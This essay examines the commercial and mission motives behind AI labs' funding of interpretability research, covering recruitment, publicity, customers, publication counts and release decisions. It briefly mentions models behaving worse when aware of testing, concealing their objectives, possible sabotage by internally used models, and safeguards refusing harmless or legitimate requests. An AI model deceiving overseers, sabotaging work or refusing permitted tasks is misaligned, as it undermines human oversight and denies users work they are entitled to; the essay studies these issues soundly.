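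Most accounts of Anthropic's appeal to recruits focus on its general mission. The technology writer Molly White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentary that credits the company with "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". According to the commentary, Anthropic lets researchers help create something enormously powerful while thinking of themselves as people who care about the dangers. OpenAI, by contrast, spent years divided over whether it was a research lab or a consumer company, and lost a lot of talent to Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic's mission would attract people even with a much smaller interpretability team.

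In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. A single case cannot show what attracts most people, but it shows that Anthropic can hire a prominent thinker on AI risk without offering him a place on the interpretability team. Public statements by new employees are rarely fully independent of the employer, and Carlsmith says he shared his post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

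The case for a hiring benefit is strongest for people who already want to study the internals of the most capable models. Anthropic can give them Claude's weights, which a university cannot, and it also lets them publish. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish. But attracting interpretability researchers to do interpretability only makes that project easier to staff. The company gains a separate business benefit when those researchers also help with other problems, or when their presence persuades other people to join.

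The labs also look for talent outside their own staff. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) mentions that Anthropic and Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers in August 2025, called "Interpretability: the next 5 years", and asked participants to contribute short papers. An employer can learn a lot at such an event about who has promising ideas. But Potts, a Stanford professor, also wrote that people in the field were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, so a lab that mainly wanted to impress AI researchers could have picked a subject with a better reputation.

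In the LessWrong exchange, one commenter argued that a company can follow its incentives and still be patient. Start-ups, for example, invest in culture and hiring even though the drawbacks show within a year, because the benefits over the following years are much larger. Another replied that leaders rarely have such foresight about every part of a company, so work with large but diffuse benefits tends to go unfunded. An interpretability team's effect on recruitment is that kind of benefit, since it is hard to tell which hires the team attracted. This makes it more likely that the founders funded the team for other reasons and that any help with recruitment was a side benefit.

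### What Golden Gate Claude advertised

Some readers of the rocket post explained NASA's budget by its military usefulness, but one thought its main purpose had been to persuade neutral countries that the American system was superior. Another suggested, as "a more cynical hypothesis", that AI companies might fund safety work to attract talent and look responsible to regulators and intellectuals.

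Golden Gate Claude, the altered model that answered as if it were a bridge, is the best example of interpretability as a public spectacle. Anthropic released it in May 2024, the same week as the research paper behind it. Visitors to the Claude website could click a bridge icon to talk to it, and it was likely to mention the bridge in response to almost any question. The programmer Simon Willison, who called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird", asked it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's supposedly orange colouring.

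Anthropic filed the announcement under "Product" on its website, but the change made Claude worse at nearly everything, so nobody would have paid for the model. It still worked very well as an explanation. Few people will read a long paper on sparse autoencoders, but anyone could see that the researchers had found a concept inside the model and could control it.

The Golden Gate Claude demonstration earned Anthropic some lasting goodwill among people who follow AI closely. When the company published two papers in 2025 on tracing a model's thoughts, Willison (2025) introduced them as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude". Readers of his programming blog may well include customers and recruits, but there is no public measure of how many applied for a job or bought a subscription as a result. The demonstration did not show that Anthropic could make a model safe,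 because strengthening a harmless concept is much easier than finding an unknown fault. A visitor might reasonably have trusted the technology less after seeing the model misidentify itself.

Olah has since reached a much larger audience. In late May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on how humanity should deal with AI. *AI, at a Crossroads* recounts that Olah spoke from the same platform as the pope that day. Such publicity is hard to buy, but he was there as a co-founder of Anthropic, and the invitation probably owed more to the company's importance and its warnings about AI than to his team's discoveries about features.

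Publicity explains much of the labs' other interpretability work less well. Few users will hear of the probes in Anthropic's and DeepMind's filters, and DeepMind published disappointing results from its own sparse autoencoders. Such work may impress other researchers, but it would do little to promote the labs to the public.

### What are business customers buying?

Dario Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between safety research and the models that companies want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Kahn lists interpretability among the research subjects that businesses also care about. In its sales material, Anthropic also says it studies the inner workings of its models so that AI remains a reliable tool for businesses.

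Customers mostly give reasons other than safety for choosing Claude. The software company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. IBM liked its ability to work with old programming languages, and Microsoft found it better than the alternative at spreadsheets and presentations. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, used it to cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 or 15 minutes. The best evidence that safety attracts customers comes from Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at Salesforce. He said that Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure.

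None of these companies mentions interpretability in Kahn's December 2025 article, even though its purpose was to show how safety helps Anthropic sell. This is weak evidence, because a journalist chose the customers and the quotations. Customers can also benefit from research without knowing about it, as when a probe makes a filter harder to beat. But when the article appeared, the probe in Claude's misuse filter was still in a trial that did not affect users, so Claude's reputation for security must have come from elsewhere.

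The word "safety" also has several meanings. A bank wants a model that does not leak its data or obey instructions hidden in a document. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Such security and reliability are worth paying for even if the bank does not care whether a future model might deceive its developers, which is the problem Anthropic's founders expected interpretability to help with.

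Customers dislike safety measures that get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the two companies introduced new models in September. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might wrongly slow or stop legitimate tasks. Anthropic told customers that its own safeguards would interfere 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity questions. Better filters may have made this possible without more risk, but Anthropic still used the promise of fewer interruptions to attract customers.

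The quality of the models seems to matter more than either. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this largely to people disliking several of its recent models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's break-ins during security exercises had also become public over the summer, which may have hurt its reputation for safety, but he does not give that as a reason.

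A small effect on sales would be enough to pay for the research. The extra revenue that Anthropic needs is

extra revenue = cost of the team ÷ profit on each extra dollar of sales

If a lab keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of running its models (an illustrative figure), a $190 million team needs to bring in an extra $475 million a year to cover its cost. That is about 1.5% of annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. Interviews with a few large customers could easily miss an effect of that size.

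Published surveys don't help much either. Kahn cites one by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes the figures, and market share doesn't show why customers bought. A better survey would ask buyers to choose between pairs of imaginary offers that differed in price, performance, security and whether the supplier had examined the model's internals. Their choices would indicate how much more they would pay for each of the last three. Until someone does this, any claim about whether interpretability helps to sell Claude is a guess.

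### When a reputation for safety costs money

Being known for safety also has commercial risks, and Anthropic gives the clearest account of them in the prospectus for its share sale. It presents its unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety, but in the risk section it warns investors what that commitment might cost them.

The most serious case began in February 2026, when President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label,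 and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" whoever wins. Customers might delay buying, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other risks the company described, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The government might also treat Anthropic's staff unfavourably in visa decisions, which would make it harder to hire researchers from abroad.

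The hostility is partly personal. In September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's supporters were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy anyway. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), concluded that the company had no plans to change its behaviour.

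The dispute has not stopped Anthropic from growing so far. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and Palantir, a large defence contractor, said in March that it would keep using Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much faster it would have grown without the dispute, and some businesses may have admired it for standing firm.

These costs come from Anthropic's limits on military use and its public advocacy. A company could fund the same interpretability research while accepting the Pentagon's terms and saying nothing about regulation. The backlash is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will risk money for some of its principles, but little evidence of why it funds interpretability.

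*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes support for safety and regulation as part of Anthropic's "brand identity". But it notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which was much weaker. This suggests that Anthropic's policy is more complicated than its brand. It does not prove that the company's concern is insincere, since Anthropic may have had good reasons to prefer one bill to the other.

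### Is publishing faults a good way to advertise?

People who suspect that labs fund interpretability to improve their reputations can point out that it looks scientific, produces attractive diagrams and suggests that the company has its technology under control. It may also bring a regulatory advantage. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it played up dangers to win support for rules it was best placed to follow.

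Interpretability researchers keep publishing embarrassing findings about their employers' models, which is a reason to doubt that labs fund the work as advertising. Anthropic's researchers did this in their study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Admitting faults can still be good for business if buyers assume that every model has some. Suppose a buyer believes that 30% of models have a serious hidden fault, and that a lab that searches carefully finds and repairs two-thirds of these faults. A model from a lab that publishes its searches then has a 10% chance of a remaining fault. If another lab publishes nothing, the buyer may think there is an even chance that it searched, which puts the risk for its model at 20%. The buyer should therefore prefer the lab that publishes, even though its papers reveal faults.

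This reasoning depends on labs fixing the faults they find, and few fixes have been publicly confirmed. It also depends on buyers understanding how common such faults are, and a less informed buyer may remember only that Claude misbehaved. The damage can be worse for a company that has promised to be careful. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says of Anthropic that safety is "central to its brand" and lists damage to business customers' trust as a possible consequence of an AI model going wrong.

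Some of Anthropic's admissions are weak evidence of candour because it had little choice about making them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, but a company that sells shares has to warn investors about serious risks. It also could not easily have kept quiet about break-ins at organisations that it had to notify. The study of Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence, because no outsider could have run the experiment.

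The LessWrong post *anthropic has solved alignment* argues that it may be pointless to look for Anthropic's real motive in what it publishes, because every move the company makes can be explained by self-interest and also serves its mission. Publishing safety research openly, for instance, would let the techniques survive if the government took over the company. This slightly overstates the case, since Anthropic could have avoided its dispute with the Pentagon by acting in its narrow commercial interest. But the argument fits interpretability papers, which cost little to publish and please several audiences.

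Publishing its models' faults may do more to help Anthropic hire researchers than to help it sell products. Few customers will read a long technical account of how a model behaves when researchers weaken one direction in its activations, but other safety researchers will, and many of them would distrust a lab that reported only good news.

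## Do other AI companies fund it, and what does that show about adoption?

At least one company outside the three frontier labs funds interpretability. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in China, released a large set of sparse autoencoders in May 2026 and presented them as tools for building better models. No comparable figures exist for what Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek spend on it. Spending is also weak evidence of whether the research changes what a company does. Anthropic now uses interpretability when it assesses new models for misalignment, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have held back a model because of what its interpretability researchers found.

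### The safety technique that spread everywhere

A common view is that AI companies adopt the safety techniques that improve their products and neglect the rest. The best example for this view is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Delaney, Guest and Williams point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that researchers first developed RLHF for safety and that it also made models much more helpful.

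A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To correct this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They then train a reward model, r, to predict which answer people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability is 88%. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the technique later that year, and other developers of chat models adopted it or a closely related one.

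Related ideas that could not yet improve a product did not spread in the same way. In debate, two copies of a model argue and a person decides which is right. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a model, and developers train a stronger model to imitate the team. Both are meant to help people supervise models whose answers they cannot easily judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on RLHF because its benefits came sooner and were more reliable.

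RLHF spread because it was useful, but that doesn't explain why anyone first funded the research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when neither company sold a chatbot. At the time, RLHF had as little apparent product use as critics later saw in interpretability.

Misuse filters fit the common view less well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Those filters added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model and blocked some legitimate requests. Few customers would pay extra to stop other people from making weapons. A company might still want the filters to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but if those benefits count as product improvements, almost any safety measure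 fits the view. The view is easier to test if it is limited to the claim that companies adopt techniques that make models better for the people who buy them.

### What the three labs published up to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one topic. They also considered how each topic might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its models more useful. The last column of the table summarises their view of usefulness.

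| Topic | Papers | Likely effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Large, and often quick |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness on unusual inputs | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May suggest ways to make models more capable |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
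| Honesty | 3 | Extremely valuable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Too long-term for most business plans |
| Unlearning | 2 | Compatible with companies' incentives |
| Model organisms (models made misaligned for study) | 1 | No immediate benefit |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |
| Control (limiting what a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little, except by allowing riskier models to be used |

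Human feedback has the most papers, as the theory predicts. Interpretability comes second, although its benefits are indirect. It has six times as many papers as honesty, which Delaney and colleagues thought would be extremely valuable to companies. But they also warned that companies have good reasons not to publish research that makes models more useful, so the labs may have done a great deal of honesty research and kept it private.

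Delaney and colleagues did not find strong commercial reasons for interpretability. Most customers would not notice progress, though it might help with hiring. Regulation could encourage the research, because a lab that understood its models well would have an advantage if the law began to require explanations. It could also discourage the research, which might make such a law more likely by showing that compliance was possible. They suggested that the number of interpretability papers might owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all companies share. They otherwise left company values out of the analysis, because it was unclear how a general concern about risk would affect the choice of topics.

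Some of their forecasts have since turned out too pessimistic. They expected model organisms to remain unattractive to companies because the work could be embarrassing and earned nothing, though they thought Anthropic might continue with it. Anthropic did continue, with a model that had a hidden objective, but OpenAI also deliberately gave GPT-4o a bad character to study it. They expected control research to grow if people outside the companies showed it was promising. By 2026 Anthropic was monitoring its own models' work for signs of sabotage.

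A later study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities and extended the period to run from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. These made up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study, and suggest that companies have little reason to publicise faults in products they are selling. Company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, invented facts and coding errors.

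However, the universities' figure was only 6%, and they had no products to protect and little access to data on how people use commercial models. Paying customers do complain about invented facts and coding errors, so companies have strong reason to work on them. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. If companies keep their most useful findings internal, counts of papers will make them look less commercially minded than they are, and make interpretability look like a larger part of their research than it is.

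### Do size and profit explain the differences?

Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers in the 2024 study by Delaney and colleagues, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind together wrote five or seven. (The study gives the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another, after a correction.) Yet Anthropic and OpenAI published about the same amount on generative AI overall. Strauss and colleagues counted 62 papers for Anthropic and 64 for OpenAI, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

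These companies were competing for many of the same customers, so if demand for explainable models had determined how much interpretability research they did, their output should have been more similar. Money can't explain the gap either, because Anthropic published the most and had the least money. It was a young company with little revenue, while Google was one of the most profitable companies in the world.

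That leaves the founders' backgrounds as the most likely explanation, since Chris Olah took his research programme with him when he left OpenAI. But the comparison covers only three companies, and one large team that publishes often is enough to produce the pattern. It supports the view that Anthropic's leaders cared about interpretability, but doesn't show whether they cared because of safety, scientific curiosity or long-term profit.

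Money matters more in comparisons with smaller developers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The average Chinese firm therefore earns about a thirtieth as much as the average of the two American firms. If an American lab with that average revenue employed 50 interpretability researchers, the average Chinese firm could afford fewer than two by spending the same share of its revenue. A small team, or none, would be weak evidence of what the firm's leaders believed.

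Neither study includes xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, and an absence of papers would be hard to interpret anyway. A company that publishes none might have no interpretability researchers, keep their work private, or rely on what other people publish. Goodfire has named Microsoft as a partner, for example, so Microsoft's own papers don't fully show its interest in interpretability.

A company can reasonably rely on others for interpretability research. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have made most of their basic methods public, and Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well suited to the work because it does not require the largest models and produces publishable results. A company could value the results highly and still pay for very little research. Unlike a company with no interest, it would apply the published methods to its own models.

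### How Alibaba uses its rivals' methods

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion weights. The team borrowed from earlier work by Anthropic and OpenAI, including a training adjustment that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. The autoencoders find up to about 130,000 features per layer, far fewer than the 16 million OpenAI extracted from GPT-4, but they cover every layer of each model.

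The Qwen team argues that researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to examine models after training, and should use them to improve models instead. The team began with a fault that any customer would notice: multilingual models sometimes slip into the wrong language. To find features for Chinese, the researchers compared each feature's average strength on Chinese text with its strength on other languages. These features grew stronger over the words before a switch, and weakening them made switches less common.

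They then added a penalty during fine-tuning:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (excess strength of the Chinese features on text in other languages)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, the share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. On a model with 8 billion, it fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and another penalty method that the team tried for comparison reached 0.70%. Scores for the larger model's general abilities fell by up to 2.9 points on some tests and rose by up to 2.4 on others. The method worked much better against unwanted Russian and Korean, but for Chinese, the advantage over the alternative nearly disappeared on the larger model.

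Another experiment dealt with endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same passage. The researchers could not just penalise the relevant features, because the same features were active when a model had good reason to repeat something, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. They had first tried using features to steer models towards better answers for reinforcement learning, but steering could not supply the precise reasoning that hard tasks need. Instead, they strengthened the repetition feature to produce bad answers on purpose, then trained the model to avoid them. This gave the model examples to learn from, which ordinary training seldom produces because the fault is so rare.

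The team also used features to choose safety training data. It found safety-related features that the existing examples seldom activated and had a language model write new examples that would activate them. A model trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples did almost as well as one trained on 120,000 real ones. Compared with training on 8,000 real examples, the mix made the model more useful but not safer. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 34.5% to 20.5%, while compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

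Alibaba's choice of problems fits the commercial theory well. The company also has a business reason to give the tools away, because they may encourage developers to build on Qwen, and some Chinese AI companies earn money indirectly through their cloud services. But the experiments used small and medium-sized models, so they are not evidence that Alibaba trains its released models this way.

They also conflict with Dario Amodei's advice not to train a model on the results of an interpretability scan. This hardly matters for unwanted Chinese text, because anyone can read the answer and see its language. But a developer that penalised a deception feature would have no such independent check.

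### From paying for research to acting on it

A lab can fund a team for years without using any of its methods in training or release decisions. Three kinds of decision would be good evidence of adoption: making an interpretability check a condition of release, changing how a model is trained because of a finding, and delaying a model because of one. (The probes in Claude's and Gemini's misuse filters also count, but they needed little of the research that the teams are best known for.)

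Anthropic has come closest to making interpretability a required check. In February 2026 it set a goal of systematically assessing its models' behaviour and tendencies by 1 October. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and abandoned targets, the company would assess any model significantly more capable than its predecessors before releasing it publicly, and the assessment would include interpretability. It wanted the interpretability work to provide information that behavioural tests could not.

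Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the rest of this plan but only moderately confident about the interpretability part, partly because applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than getting it ready for release. Anthropic treated slow work as a risk to the interpretability goal rather than to the release date, which suggests that it would usually have released a model without waiting for the interpretability researchers to finish.

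The rules for models used only inside the company were looser. Anthropic could let a new model start work before the assessment was complete, and expected to do so in most cases. Yet Anthropic expects that sabotage, in the near term, is most plausible from models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those models could interfere with the training and testing of their successors. A dangerous model might therefore do its damage before public release, when the check was strictest.

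The policy also describes goals of this kind as "not hard commitments". They are public targets against which the company grades itself. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are less specific about methods. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage, which may include evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive, but it lets developers decide how to obtain that evidence.

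On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. In the same update, it retired its public goal for this work while reconsidering which targets were most useful for alignment. Anthropic still uses interpretability in its assessments, but no public target now requires it to.

Anthropic also announced that it had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company was evidently willing to drop a safety procedure that added no information, but it kept interpretability, which is some of the best evidence that the research contributes to its assessments. However, dropping interpretability from the system cards would have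 been much more conspicuous than dropping an internal review, so Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep it. The evidence would be stronger if the company published how often interpretability had revealed something that other tests missed.

Outsiders cannot easily see changes in training. Anthropic's researchers found the badly translated examples that were probably making Claude Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language, but the company has not said whether it removed them. Goodfire removed bad data and retrained a model, but the model belonged to Ai2.

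An interpretability check can change a release decision only when its result differs from those of simpler tests. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved worse when researchers weakened its awareness of being tested. Anthropic released it anyway, which was defensible because it still did better than the older Sonnet 4. A stronger test of adoption would be a model that passed every behavioural test but showed clear signs of hidden misalignment in its activations. The company would then have to choose between launching on schedule and acting on its interpretability team's findings. As far as is publicly known, no lab has yet faced that choice.

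### What a delay would reveal

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The interpretability budget is a poor test of that claim because it is small compared with the company's revenue.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, shows how little such a budget should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a lab's leaders are motivated by safety or by ordinary commercial reasons. A safety-minded lab might have a 90% chance of funding a team that costs 1% of its research budget, and a commercially minded lab a 60% chance. The existence of the team then raises the observer's estimate that the motive is safety from 50% to

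0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Now suppose the lab delays a profitable model because of an interpretability finding. If a safety-minded lab has a 40% chance of doing that and a commercial one a 5% chance, the estimated probability that the lab is safety-minded rises from 50% to 89%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values, because an action is good evidence of a motive when people without that motive would rarely take it.

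If a new model would have increased Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a six-week delay in releasing it would have cost about $380 million at the rate of sales in the first half of 2026. That is twice the estimated yearly cost of the interpretability team.

Anthropic did accept a delay of about that length in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which moved the pretraining of the company's next model from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. In the same essay, he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. The company may therefore also hope to improve interpretability, but he did not attribute the delay to it.

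One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was using the time and chips for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. Neither had inside information. If the delay fell in a natural gap between training runs, it set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks.

Anthropic's own policy makes the delay more surprising. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier scaling policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced this approach in the 2026 version, reasoning that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the share-offering document that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down by itself, at least briefly.

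*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. This may be the imitation that Amodei hopes for. It also makes Anthropic's delay weaker evidence that its convictions are unusual, because a company loses less by waiting when its main rival is waiting too.

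Deutscher also reports that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, which may reveal more about its priorities. At the company's average cost per employee, they would cost at least $120 million a year, and they would otherwise be doing different work. When OpenAI's Superalignment team had to compete with products for chips, it reportedly lost. Anthropic has not said how many of the engineers will work on interpretability. If few do, that would suggest its leaders consider the research worth funding but put other safety work first when good engineers are scarce.
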